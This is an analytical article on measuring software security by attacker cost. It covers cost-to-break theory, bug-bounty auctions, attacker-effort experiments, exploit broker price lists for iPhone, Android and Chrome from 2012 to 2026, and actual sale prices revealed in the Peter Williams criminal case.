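# Attacker Cost and Exploit Prices as Measures of Security Progress

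## Measuring security by what it costs to break

Attacker cost, in computer security, is the money, time and skill someone has to spend to break into a system. Defenders use it as evidence that a system has become safer, on the principle that a system is as secure as it is costly to break. They point to the rising prices buyers offer for ways into an iPhone, failed attempts at hacking contests, attacks that now need several flaws instead of one, and the number of days attackers take to exploit a newly published flaw. Developers of AI models have begun to report a related measure, the hours an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards against dangerous use.

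A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something its owner forbids. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses one or more vulnerabilities. Finding a flaw and turning it into an exploit are separate tasks with separate costs. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor (the software's maker) does not know about or has not yet patched, or an exploit for one. If a single flaw does not give an attacker control of the whole device, the attacker needs a full chain, which is a set of exploits that together lead from first contact to control. An exploit is zero-click if it works without any action by the victim.

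A mitigation makes whole classes of vulnerability harder to exploit without fixing each flaw. Hardening is a broader term for any change that raises the cost of an attack for an attacker with given skill and tools. Exploit brokers are firms that buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. An offer price is the maximum a buyer publicly says it will pay, and a sale price is what a buyer paid in a documented transaction.

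### Why counting features or flaws fails

Security is hard to observe because a mail server that nobody can break has the same clean record as one that nobody has attacked. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, so vendors cannot charge more for a secure product and have little reason to build one, as Ozment argued in *Bug Auctions* (2004).

Vendors have tried to fill the gap by advertising security features. Schechter (2002) objected in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* that rivals copy each other's features until every product has them all and every vendor still claims to be the most secure. Competing on features may even do harm, since adding barely tested ones takes time away from fixing the old ones. Official grades have a similar weakness. The Orange Book, a 1985 US Defense Department scheme, ranked systems by their design and development. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues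 (1993) pointed out in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* that a better grade may well go with better resistance to attack but cannot guarantee it.

Counting vulnerabilities is also a flawed measure, though it looks more objective. The count depends partly on how many people use a product, and it is available only after they have used it for a while. In a parable by Ozment, a firm pays outsiders to look for flaws in its product and fixes the four they find. A larger competitor, which has paid nobody to look, then advertises that its own product has had no vulnerabilities and takes the customers.

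Even a complete count would mislead, because flaws differ in what they give an attacker and in how hard they are to use. Julisch (2009), in *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications*, calls adding up unlike vulnerabilities "a meaningless exercise" and proposes a weighted sum instead. Each flaw's weight is the product of the probability that it is present, the share of the system's value that it exposes, and the share of potential attackers skilled enough to use it. Ten flaws that are certainly present, each exposing a tenth of the system's value to the most skilled 1% of attackers, add up to 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01. One default password that exposes everything to 90% of attackers scores 0.9, ninety times as much. Julisch concedes that many of these inputs are difficult or impossible to obtain, so although the formula shows what is wrong with a bare count, it is not a usable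 replacement.

*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, models an industrial control system before and after a round of security fixes. The fixes removed 86% of the system's known vulnerabilities. But the attacker's best path ran through a component that had lost only 42% of its vulnerabilities, and the estimated time to compromise that component rose by just 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill. McQueen and colleagues admit that the model relies on a good deal of guesswork about attackers. The gap between the share of vulnerabilities removed and the increase in compromise time does not depend much on those guesses, though, because fixes away from the easiest path raise the number removed but hardly slow the attacker.

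### Cost to break and its two bounds

Schechter proposed measuring security by the price of finding a flaw rather than by the number of flaws. He defined a system's cost to break as the "lowest expected cost for anyone" to find a vulnerability in it and exploit it. "Lowest" and "anyone" mean that the cheapest attacker using the cheapest route sets the figure, however much the average attacker would have to spend. "Expected" means that the figure includes the cost of failed attempts. If a search costs $5,000 and succeeds one time in ten, the expected cost of a success is $50,000. The figure also includes the cost of developing a working exploit.

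The idea came from cryptography, where analysts estimate a cipher's strength by pricing the cheapest hardware and the best known method for breaking it. In Schechter's example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants to make money. He adds in a footnote that this holds only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

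With mass-market software thieves usually can. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, work out what an exploit is worth to a thief who uses it on one victim after another. Let *s* be the chance that a break-in succeeds, *L* the loot, *c* the chance of conviction, *F* the cost of the punishment, and *d* the chance that any one use gives the exploit away, so that the vendor patches the flaw. Each break-in earns *sL* − *cF* on average, and an exploit lasts for 1/*d* uses on average, so its value is

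(*sL* − *cF*) / *d*.

With invented figures of *s* = 0.8, *L* = $10,000, *c* = 0.01, *F* = $100,000 and *d* = 0.05, each break-in earns $7,000 and the exploit lasts for twenty break-ins, so it is worth $140,000. Breaking the software would have to cost more than that to deter this thief, although no single victim has more than $10,000 to lose. If the victims share information about attacks, so that *d* doubles to 0.1, the exploit's value drops to $70,000 even though the software is unchanged. The price a buyer will pay for an exploit is different from the cost of producing it, and only the production cost is a property of the system. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), a later summary of this line of work, defines "security strength" as the expected cost of finding a vulnerability, while "security risk" depends on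 how many adversaries there are and what they stand to gain.

Nobody can measure a system's cost to break directly, but Schechter gave two procedures for setting upper and lower bounds on it. Suppose firms A and B sell rival mail programs. Firm A offers $40,000 for a working exploit against B's program, and somebody sells it one. A criminal could have bought the same exploit from the same seller at the same price, so the cost to break B's program is at most $40,000. It is probably lower, since the seller presumably made a profit.

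Firm A spends more on its own program, offering $60,000 for every distinct vulnerability that anyone reports and fixing each one. It pays $540,000 for nine reports, after which no more come in. The argument is that anyone who thought they could find another flaw for less than $60,000 would have done so for the profit, so the cost to break A's program is now at least $60,000. This lower bound is above the upper bound for B's program, so A can advertise its product as more secure. If the exploit for B's program had cost $70,000, the two ranges would have overlapped and A could not have ranked the programs.

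The claim also stops being true once B fixes the flaw. Schechter therefore wanted a trusted third party to confirm the purchase and keep the details from B. This leaves B's customers exposed to a flaw that at least two outsiders know about.

The upper bound is more reliable than the lower bound. A single sale is enough to establish an upper bound. The price can mislead if the seller found the flaw by luck, but the exploit exists and somebody sold it for that amount. A lower bound is inferred from the fact that nobody has claimed a reward, which can happen for several reasons. Suppose that, after the nine fixes, three people could still break A's program, with work worth $20,000, $45,000 and $90,000 respectively. The true cost to break is $20,000. The $60,000 reward will reveal this only if the people who could claim it know that it exists, are willing to sell to the vendor, and are as skilled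 as the attackers. If the $20,000 expert works for an intelligence agency and the $45,000 one has never heard of the offer, nobody claims the reward, and A advertises three times the true figure in good faith.

Other buyers may also outbid the vendor. If a broker pays $300,000 for such an exploit, someone who spent $20,000 finding it has no reason to accept $60,000 from the vendor. Ozment grants that the vendor will never hear of flaws that are worth more on the black market than the reward, or flaws that their finders would rather use themselves. Vendors' real reward programmes follow Schechter's design only loosely, and all these gaps apply to them.

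### The reward as an auction

A flat reward is also a wasteful way to find a price, since the vendor pays $60,000 even for flaws that took an afternoon to find. Schechter proposed starting the reward low and raising it until somebody claims it. Suppose Alice can find a flaw for $8,000 and Bob, the next cheapest tester, can find it for $15,000. Alice won't claim a reward below $8,000, and if she waits until it is much above $15,000, Bob will claim it first. The claim should come between the two figures, which saves the vendor money and gives it an estimate of the cost to break.

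Ozment recognised this as an auction with one buyer, the vendor, in which the price rises until a seller accepts it. This reverses a Dutch auction, where the price falls until a buyer accepts it. In his example, the reward starts at $100, resets to $100 after each report, and reaches $436 after fourteen days without one. (He gives the rate of increase as a dollar a day, but his figures only work at a dollar an hour.) After the product's release, the vendor restarts the reward at $250 and sends out press releases when it reaches $1,018 unclaimed.

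Treating the reward as an auction suggests that the price of a flaw depends on much besides the flaw itself. One extra bidder can help the buyer more than adjusting the auction's rules. Bug hunters also have to put effort into learning a product before they can search it, whether or not they ever find anything. Those who already know the product can sell the next flaw for less. So the price of a flaw can fall because more people have learned the product, or stay high because few have, while the product itself stays the same.

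Testers can also agree to hold back reports until the price goes up. An engineer inside the firm could plant a flaw and split the reward with a friend outside. A tester could report a flaw, collect the reward, and then sell the same flaw to criminals to use before the patch is out. Ozment suggests remedies such as keeping the number of testers secret and withholding part of the payment if attackers use the flaw before the patch is out, but says they do not fully solve these problems.

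Ozment ends with five deeper problems, including the expense, the bad publicity from a stream of patches, and the loss of reports that researchers used to send in for free. Two of his points affect the measurement itself. First, complex products tend to attract a burst of new bug reports after release, because customers use them in ways that no tester had thought of, so a bound that a vendor established during testing may not hold after release. The second point concerns how flaws are distributed in a program. If they are distributed at random, so that two testers seldom find the same one, Alice can wait to sell without worrying that Bob will beat her to it. Her price then depends more on her patience than on her costs. Ozment thinks the evidence favours some flaws being easier to find than others, which would preserve the competition between testers, but he calls for more investigation.

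### Effort in place of time

Schechter measured attackers' work in dollars. Nine years earlier, Littlewood and colleagues had approached the problem through reliability engineering, which describes a machine by its time to failure, for example, by the probability that it runs for a thousand hours or the average time between breakdowns. They wanted a similar measure for security breaches but found that time was the wrong variable. A system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach, an attacker may do most of her learning on another machine, and a bribe takes almost no time. They proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, which was meant to include money, elapsed time, skill and experience.

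The effort needed to breach a system, *E*, is a random variable, and the system's security is a curve, *R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*), which gives the probability that the system survives an attack of effort *e*. In the simplest case, the chance of a breach in the next hour of work doesn't depend on how long the attacker has already worked, and the curve is exponential. If the mean effort to breach is 40 hours, the system has an 82% chance of surviving an eight-hour day of attack, a 37% chance of surviving 40 hours and an 8% chance of surviving 100.

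Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attacks fit the exponential model, in which the chance of success per hour stays constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which should lower that chance over time, but they also learn as they go, which should raise it. The two effects might or might not cancel out. Some systems might also survive any amount of effort. The model implies that a thousand people who each try for an hour are as dangerous as one person who tries for a thousand hours, and Littlewood and colleagues left open whether that is reasonable. They called for experiments with "tame" attackers.

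Such an experiment was already under way at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot. The target was a working network of 22 Sun workstations with a shared file server, set up as the vendor recommended. It had no planted flaws, and other people kept using it as usual. The plan called for ten to fifteen attackers, all final-year computer engineering students with ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not to the server. They reported on their own work while an experimenter monitored the system. The researchers deliberately chose students of similar ability because they did not know how to include expertise in the effort variable.

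*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) drew on this and later experiments to divide attacks into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers find their way around and seldom breach anything; *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) attributes any breach at this stage to pure luck. Breaches are much more frequent in the standard attack phase. In the last phase, attackers have to invent something new, and their chance of success drops again. The times between breaches in the standard phase fitted an exponential distribution, which suggested that the ordinary mathematics of reliability might also apply to security.

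This is encouraging, but *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), the doctoral thesis that grew out of the work, describes an exponential model only as "not improbable" for that phase. The good fit also comes from the phase where breaches were plentiful. Hunting for a zero-day in a well-defended phone is presumably closer to the innovative phase, where breaches were rarer and the model is less useful.

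Even the unit of effort was unclear. McQueen and colleagues, who needed a figure for their own model, understood the Chalmers experiments to show that a pair of students took about four hours per breach. They could not tell whether this meant four hours of work in total or four hours for each student, and settled on a total of eight, "somewhat arbitrarily".

### Four questions for any such measure

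Exploit prices, contest results, chain lengths and expert hours are all indirect measures of what it costs to break a system. An analyst has to answer the same four questions about each measure before treating a change in it as evidence of hardening.

1. Does it track cost, or something else? In the thief's sum above, the value of an exploit halved because victims had begun to share information. Prices also move with the number of buyers and sellers, and an unclaimed reward may only mean that somebody else pays better.

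2. Does it hold the attacker's skill and tools fixed? McQueen and colleagues assume that a novice has 50 ready-made exploits to hand, the number then available from the public Metasploit site, and that an expert has 450. By their formula, a component with 20 known vulnerabilities has a 10% chance of falling to something in the novice's kit and a 61% chance of falling to something in the expert's. If somebody publishes the expert's kit, the novice's odds become 61% as well, with the component unchanged.

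3. Does it cover the cheapest route in? The cost to break is a minimum, so a figure for any one route can only set a ceiling on it. Littlewood and colleagues counted bribery and blackmail as attacks on the system. If an administrator would hand over a password for $5,000, it makes no difference to the minimum whether an exploit costs $100,000 or $1 million.

4. Does it mean the same across targets and years? Julisch notes that security has no equivalent of the metre or the gram, and that even "time required to break a password" has no value until someone specifies the hardware and software. The same holds for a reward of $60,000. If it goes unclaimed for a year on a program that thousands of skilled people examine, that is fairly good evidence of strength. On a program that three people have looked at, it is evidence of very little.

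## Published broker prices for iPhone, Android and Chrome exploits

People who argue that phones and browsers have become harder to hack often cite exploit brokers' advertised prices. The best-known estimate from 2012 put an iPhone exploit at no more than $250,000, and by 2024 one broker was offering up to $7 million.

However, an advertised offer does not set either of Schechter's bounds. A broker that advertises $7 million may never have paid it, and brokers do not reveal which offers go unclaimed. Offers indicate the cost to break only to the extent that they follow sellers' costs.

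### Offers from 2012 to 2026

Andy Greenberg compiled the first widely read price list, a rough one based on conversations with people in the trade, for his Forbes article *Shopping For Zero-Days* (2012). His figures were estimates of the going rate, whereas the later ones are bids. He assumed an exclusive sale, the newest version of the software and no warning to the vendor. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats some of his ranges and cautions that they may not reflect the true value of the market, since many of the biggest purchases probably happen among more secretive buyers and sellers.

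Most of the later figures come from three brokers. Chaouki Bekrar founded Zerodium in 2015. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Zerodium was the first to bring the trade into the open by publishing price lists. Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, buys exploits for a group of institutional clients. Operation Zero, in St Petersburg, sells only to Russian buyers.

Most of the figures in the table below come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled from press reports, leaks, court records and archived price lists. Its figures need checking, despite the word "Confirmed" in the title. The Christian Science Monitor's *The secret world of vulnerability hunters* confirms that Zerodium was offering $1.5 million for an iOS exploit in early 2017. Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* (2019)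 and Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market* confirm the 2019 phone offers, except for Crowdfense's. The figures for early 2026 come from Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*. In August 2025, TechCrunch reported the offer from Advanced Security Solutions, the newest entrant and another firm in the Emirates.

| Date | Buyer | iOS | Android | Chrome |
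|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Forbes estimate | $100,000–250,000 | $30,000–60,000 | $80,000–200,000 |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | – | – |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million zero-click, $1.5 million one-click | – | $500,000 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million (Windows) |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million zero-click, $1 million one-click | $2.5 million zero-click | – |
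| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million | – |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| August 2025 | Operation Zero | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | – |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million for a tool against any smartphone | same offer | – |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | $2–3 million mobile, $1.5 million desktop |

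A one-click exploit requires the victim to open a link. Zerodium never raised its top phone offers above the 2019 level before it closed in 2025. The $2.5 million from Operation Zero is the least certain figure here because its only source is the compilation.

Contemporary reports disagree on some of these prices. Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* put the 2015 iOS offer at $150,000, while WIRED put it at $500,000. Growth to January 2019 is about 125% a year from the lower figure and about 55% from the higher one. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the European Union's computer emergency team, misreports Zerodium's recent $500,000 cut to its offer for one-click iOS chains as a cut to its zero-click offer, which had been $2 million since January.

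Every figure is also a maximum. In 2019 Zerodium gave its range as $2,000 to $2 million per submission, according to Security Affairs. The exploit developer Mark Dowd put Zerodium's $2.5 million Android offer on a conference slide and stressed the words "up to". He discussed the slide on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. There are far fewer records of what buyers have actually paid.

### An estimate of 44% a year

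The main academic study of these lists is *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers*, which Dellago, Simpson and Woods presented at the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security in 2022. It compares the prices that Zerodium had published since 2016 and Crowdfense since 2019 across targets and types of exploit. According to a summary of the talk on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, full chains with persistence, which keep the attacker's access after a reboot, drew seven-figure offers. Offers for messaging app exploits were in the high six figures, and those for browser and email exploits were in the low six figures.

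Woods asked in the talk whether exploit prices can measure the cost of compromise. He found some evidence that they can, since brokers offer more for zero-click exploits and for persistent ones. But he pointed out that brokers sometimes post a temporary bounty for one product, so demand must affect prices too.

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* cites the study's estimate that published offers grew by about 44% a year. At that rate, a price doubles roughly every 23 months. Growth rates calculated from the table vary with the choice of broker and dates. From the top of the Forbes ranges to Crowdfense's 2024 list, prices grew by about 45% a year for Android, 32% for iOS and 25% for Chrome. Crowdfense's iOS offer rose from $3 million to $7 million in about five years, or 18% a year, and then stayed there. Zerodium's zero-click iOS offer did not rise after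 January 2019. If Zerodium's first iOS offer of $500,000 had grown by 44% a year, it would have reached about $20 million by early 2026, nearly three times Crowdfense's offer at that time.

The grugq (2022), a former broker and the pseudonymous middleman in Greenberg's article, dismissed this kind of research. He wrote that a new paper's "in-depth analysis of the Zerodium brochures" was on a par with other work in the field, whose findings, he said, suggest a method involving monkeys and dartboards. He did not name the paper or give an argument. Still, "brochures" is a fair word for the data, since brokers publish price lists to attract sellers.

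### Why rising offers might mean hardening

In January 2019, Zerodium raised its top offer for iOS exploits from $1.5 million to $2 million, and its offer for WhatsApp and iMessage exploits from $500,000 to $1 million. Schneier, a security writer, relayed the usual interpretation at the time, that the higher prices showed that demand was growing and that "reliably compromising these targets is becoming increasingly hard".

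Nobody will keep producing exploits that sell for less than they cost to produce. Suppose a team of four, each costing $300,000 a year, used to build an iPhone chain in three months, for a total of $300,000. If new mitigations stretch the job to a year, it costs $1.2 million, and if half of all attempts now fail, the expected cost of a success is $2.4 million. A broker still offering $500,000 would soon have no suppliers.

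In 2012, iOS exploits cost more than Android ones partly because Apple's security features were, in Greenberg's words, "significantly tougher". *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of software flaws, cites industry participants who attribute later price increases to the work becoming more complex and time-consuming. These participants know the work firsthand, but they also sell exploits, which may bias their explanation.

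The pattern Dellago and colleagues found within the lists is better evidence than the rise over time, because two prices on one broker's list have the same buyer, date and legal setting. But a zero-click exploit is both harder to build and more useful to a spy, since the victim has no link to open and so no reason for suspicion. A buyer would pay extra for that even if the exploit took no more work to build, so difficulty alone can't explain the premium.

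Zerodium, quoted by Security Affairs, listed the target's security as one of several factors in its pricing. The others include the target's popularity, how many versions the exploit covers and how reliably it works. Greenberg had likewise found that a Mac exploit might sell for a fraction of the price of a Windows exploit because more people used Windows.

In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, a hardware-backed defence against exploits that corrupt a device's memory, with the iPhone 17. This was a large improvement in security, but Crowdfense's top iOS offer was $7 million both before the launch and in early 2026. Crowdfense may not have updated its list, but in that case the list is a poor way to detect hardening when it happens.

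### More buyers or a harder phone

Rising demand alone can raise prices in the same way that hardening does. Suppose six teams can each build one iPhone chain a year, at costs of $0.4 million, $0.6 million, $0.9 million, $1.3 million, $1.8 million and $2.4 million, including failed attempts. Two governments want one chain each and can spend up to $3 million each. They have to pay at least $0.6 million, or the second team will not build one. If they pay more than $0.9 million, the third team can profitably undercut the others. The price therefore falls between those two figures, say at $0.7 million.

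Now suppose three more governments enter the market with the same budgets. Five buyers need five teams, so the price has to cover the fifth team's $1.8 million but stay below the sixth team's $2.4 million. Say it settles at $2 million. The price has almost tripled, even though Apple has not changed its code. The phone's cost to break is still $400,000, because the cheapest team can still break in for that amount.

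If the number of governments stays at two but Apple adds a mitigation that triples every team's costs, the two cheapest teams need $1.2 million and $1.8 million, and the third needs $2.7 million. The price is again about $2 million. The listed price rises from $700,000 to $2 million in both cases, though the cost to break is $400,000 in the first and $1.2 million in the second.

Richer buyers can raise prices just as additional buyers can. If only two teams can build an exploit chain and three governments each want one, the two that get one have to outbid the third. If the most the third would pay rises from $1 million to $5 million, the price rises too, even though the teams' costs haven't changed.

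Economists call this an identification problem. Supply and demand both affect the price, so a price change alone does not show which of them shifted. The number of sales would help distinguish the two. In the example, five chains sell when demand rises, but only two sell when the phone becomes harder to exploit. Brokers publish prices but not the number of sales, so outsiders usually cannot make this comparison.

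Demand probably did grow over the period. Schneier's *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* described governments and their suppliers in 2012 as new buyers in a growing market that was already larger than most people realised. In 2019 Security Affairs attributed the higher offers for WhatsApp exploits to demand. Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for a full chain of Telegram exploits in March 2025, presumably more because its Russian customers wanted to read particular people's messages than because of any change in Telegram.

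### September 2019 and May 2020

Zerodium has twice said publicly how many exploits it was receiving, and outsiders can learn more from those statements than from the price changes that came with them.

On September 3, 2019, Zerodium offered $2.5 million for a zero-click Android chain with persistence, the first time it had priced Android above iOS. It also cut its offer for a one-click iOS chain from $1.5 million to $1 million. Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, told Vice that the market was "flooded by iOS exploits", mostly Safari and iMessage chains, and that Zerodium had started refusing some of them. He said that many researchers had moved into iOS exploitation full time, while Android was getting harder to exploit with every release.

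Prices for iOS chains fell while more of them were on offer, so supply had grown. Falling demand would also have lowered prices, but it would not explain why more chains arrived. It is unclear why supply grew. iOS may have become weaker, as Bekrar claimed, or more people may have been looking for exploits in it.

The price history supports the second explanation, at least in part. Zerodium had raised the one-click offer from $1 million to $1.5 million that January. If the price tracked hardening, the iPhone would have become 50% harder to hack and then lost that whole gain within eight months. It seems more likely that the high price attracted researchers, whose work then brought the price down. Ozment's point about learning applies here, because the cost of breaking iOS falls as more researchers come to know it well, even if iOS is no less hardened.

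Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, the director of Crowdfense, agreed that more iOS exploit chains were available but told Vice that not all of them were "intelligence-grade". He said many researchers were seeking the top payouts but could not deliver what buyers needed. Counting submissions therefore overstates the supply of exploits a government would use.

Android prices are harder to interpret because nobody published quantities for Android exploits. Bekrar attributed the prices to hardening. Zapparoli Manzoni gave two other reasons. The first, purely a matter of demand, was that some important people had switched to Android, which made a good chain "immediately more valuable". The second was that Android has so many versions that it is almost impossible to find a chain that works on all of them, while a chain that works on a current iPhone will mostly work on every iPhone with the same software.

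Variety of this kind raises the cost of a universal chain without protecting any one phone. Suppose a chain for a single model costs $300,000, and making it work on ten popular models costs $2 million. A buyer who wants to cover all ten will pay $2 million, but an attacker who knows which phone the target carries needs to spend only $300,000. The offer price for a universal chain includes the cost of covering many models, so it overstates the cost of attacking a particular phone.

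CERT-EU also suggested that the price may have risen because nobody yet had a working exploit for Android 10, which had come out at the start of the same month. That effect would last only until somebody built one.

The second episode came in May 2020. Zerodium announced on Twitter that it would stop buying iOS privilege escalations (which give an attacker deeper access to the system), remote code execution exploits for Safari, and sandbox escapes (which break out of the restricted environment where a browser handles web pages) for two to three months because it had received too many. It also expected its prices for one-click iOS chains without persistence to fall. Bekrar wrote that iOS security was in a terrible state, and that little protected it apart from the difficulty of persistence and pointer authentication, a hardware check that detects tampering with the addresses a program jumps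 to.

Meanwhile, Zerodium's top iOS offer remained at $2 million. The suspension covered the parts of a one-click chain, not complete zero-click chains, so it was compatible with that offer, but the headline price did not reflect the glut. When a broker with too many submissions stops buying instead of cutting its price, its published prices don't change.

Both episodes are evidence against treating broker offers as a direct measure of how well software is hardened. They are weaker evidence that iOS security had deteriorated, because a buyer benefits from telling sellers that exploits are plentiful, and Zerodium saw only part of the market. Vice pointed out that some firms deal only with a few allied governments, and that China at times tightly controls the exploit developers within its borders. One broker may therefore have a glut of exploits while another has a shortage.

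### What else moves an offer

The products on the lists have changed along with the prices, most clearly for Chrome. Crowdfense's headline Chrome offer was $1.5 million in 2019, for Chrome on Windows, and $3 million in 2024. Trend Micro lists the $3 million as the top of the range for a one-click chain on phones, which includes a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation. The desktop offer was still $1.5 million in early 2026, so it had fallen after inflation.

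The earlier Chrome figures have the opposite problem. The top price fell from $200,000 in the Forbes estimate to $80,000 in Zerodium's first list. The Forbes figure estimates what governments paid for exclusive use, while Zerodium's is a new broker's opening bid, so the drop does not mean Chrome became 60% easier to exploit. The two figures share a column only because no better data is available.

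Publicity is another reason to announce a large figure. A broker pays nothing until somebody submits a chain that meets all the offer's conditions, and the press will report the offer either way. Zerodium announced a temporary $1 million bounty for iOS in 2015, twice its regular list price. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* treats Operation Zero's $20 million offer as a marketing announcement and reports that its founder, Sergey Zelenyuk, had lowered the figure to $2.5 million by August 2025. Phones did not become eight times easier to break in those two years, so the drop does not measure a change in their security.

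Exclusivity also raises the price. Zerodium bought only exploits that the seller would not sell to anyone else or report to the vendor. A seller who could get $400,000 from each of three agencies will want at least $1.2 million to sell to only one, however little the exploit cost to find. Exclusivity benefits the buyer too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* argues that owners of a shared exploit have reason to use it quickly, before someone else's carelessness makes it useless.

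Shortening an exploit's life can push its price down or up. If access to iPhones is worth $250,000 a month to a buyer, a chain that works for a year is worth up to $3 million. If Apple starts finding and patching flaws twice as fast, the chain is worth at most $1.5 million, even though the phone has become safer. But a buyer who cannot do without access now needs two chains a year, and if many buyers are in that position, the extra demand may push the price back up. Buyers and sellers share the risk of a patch through their contracts. Greenberg reported that some buyers paid in instalments that stopped if the vendor patched the flaw. In the market that Dellago and colleagues studied, the continuing payments could also cover maintenance to keep an exploit working after a patch. Part of the apparent price of a break-in may therefore be payment for continuing service.

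Prices for exploits of the same phone also vary with the buyer's country and habits, even though the phone is equally hard to break. The grugq told Greenberg in 2012 that Chinese prices were "very depressed" because many hackers there sold only to their own government. According to *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), the US government insists on very high levels of accuracy, trust and stealth, so it tends to buy expensive, "exquisite" exploits. China uses shorter contract cycles and keeps using exploits after the vendor has patched the flaw. If more buyers worldwide adopted the US government's requirements, offers would rise without the phones becoming more secure.

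Legal risk probably also raises the price a seller demands. The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, which makes any dealings with it dangerous for an American researcher. ForkLog observes that even a lawful broker can lose that status once its tools turn up in a scandal over spying on journalists or politicians. A researcher who would accept $2 million from a trusted buyer may want several times as much if the sale could send her to prison.

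Inflation accounts for little of the increase. US consumer prices rose by just over a third between 2012 and 2024, so the 28-fold rise in the top iOS price is about 20-fold after adjusting for inflation. Exploit developers' pay may matter more. If competition from other employers doubles their pay, an exploit that takes the same number of hours to develop costs twice as much.

Finally, price lists disappear, as Zerodium's did when the firm closed in 2025, ending the longest series from a single buyer. ForkLog links the firm's decline to richer rivals that outbid it and to faster software updates that shortened the life of the exploits it bought. A chart that switches from Zerodium's prices to Crowdfense's when Zerodium closed shows the top iOS offer jumping from $2 million to $7 million at that point, but Crowdfense had been offering up to $7 million since 2024, while Zerodium was still advertising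 $2 million.

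## What exploits have actually sold for

People who buy and sell exploits seldom disclose the price. Most of what outsiders know about completed sales comes from one criminal case, one hacked company's emails and a few participants who talked. In the criminal case, the most recent and most often quoted of these sources, Peter Williams sold eight stolen items to Operation Zero, the Russian broker that advertised up to $20 million for a phone exploit in 2023.

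### The Williams contracts

Williams worked for Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant builds exploits and sells them only to the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025, he copied code from the company's offline network and sold it under the name John Taylor. He became Trenchant's general manager during that time. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced to 87 months in prison in February 2026. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes the stolen items as eight "cyber-exploit components", sold for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency.

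Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, by Kim Zetter, reports the public terms of three contracts from court papers. Williams agreed to sell the first item for about $240,000 in April 2022, another for $2 million in December 2023, and the last for $500,000 in June 2025. Operation Zero generally paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked and owed the rest only if the code kept working. For the last item, it was to pay $300,000 at once and $100,000 on each of two later dates. In one case, Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

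The eight contracts together were worth more than $4 million. The three known prices total $2.74 million, which leaves an average of roughly $250,000 for each of the other five, including any payments for support. Prosecutors say Williams collected about $1.3 million. If that is all he received, and $300,000 of it was for the last item, the $2 million contract had paid him at most about $1 million, even if he got nothing for the other six. Much of the money in these contracts was conditional, and the FBI confronted Williams before the last instalments were due.

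A much larger figure in the case is the $35 million that, according to the Department of Justice, Williams admitted costing his employer. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* traces that figure to Williams himself, who told FBI agents that Items 1 and 3 alone were worth about that much. Trenchant's own account of its losses is sealed. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution. Zero Day later reported that the judge ordered Williams to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, in addition to the $1.3 million he already owed.

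Williams sold Item 1 for $240,000. Trenchant could license the same code to several agencies for years, while Williams was selling a copy, which helps explain the gap. A tool that lasts three years would bring in $15 million if five customers each paid $1 million a year. None of these figures measures what Trenchant spent to build Item 1.

### $162,000 against $20 million

At $1.3 million for eight items, the average price was about $162,000. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, compares this with Operation Zero's $20 million offer to show how far sale prices fall below advertised ones. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* puts the ratio of advertised price to sale price at 124 to 1 and calls the gap the "single most important data point in modern pricing analysis".

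The comparison between Williams's proceeds and the $20 million offer doesn't deserve that much weight. Williams had received $1.3 million by the time he was caught, while $20 million is a full price. The contracts averaged about $500,000 per item, a fortieth of the offer. The offer also dates from September 2023, well over a year after the first contract. The $2 million contract came about two months after the offer, and the court papers describe its price as "consistent with a public bug bounty" that the buyer had advertised. Almost any price would have been consistent with the advertised range of $200,000 to $20 million. Still, this is the one contract that the court papers compare with the offer, and its price is a tenth of the maximum rather than a hundredth.

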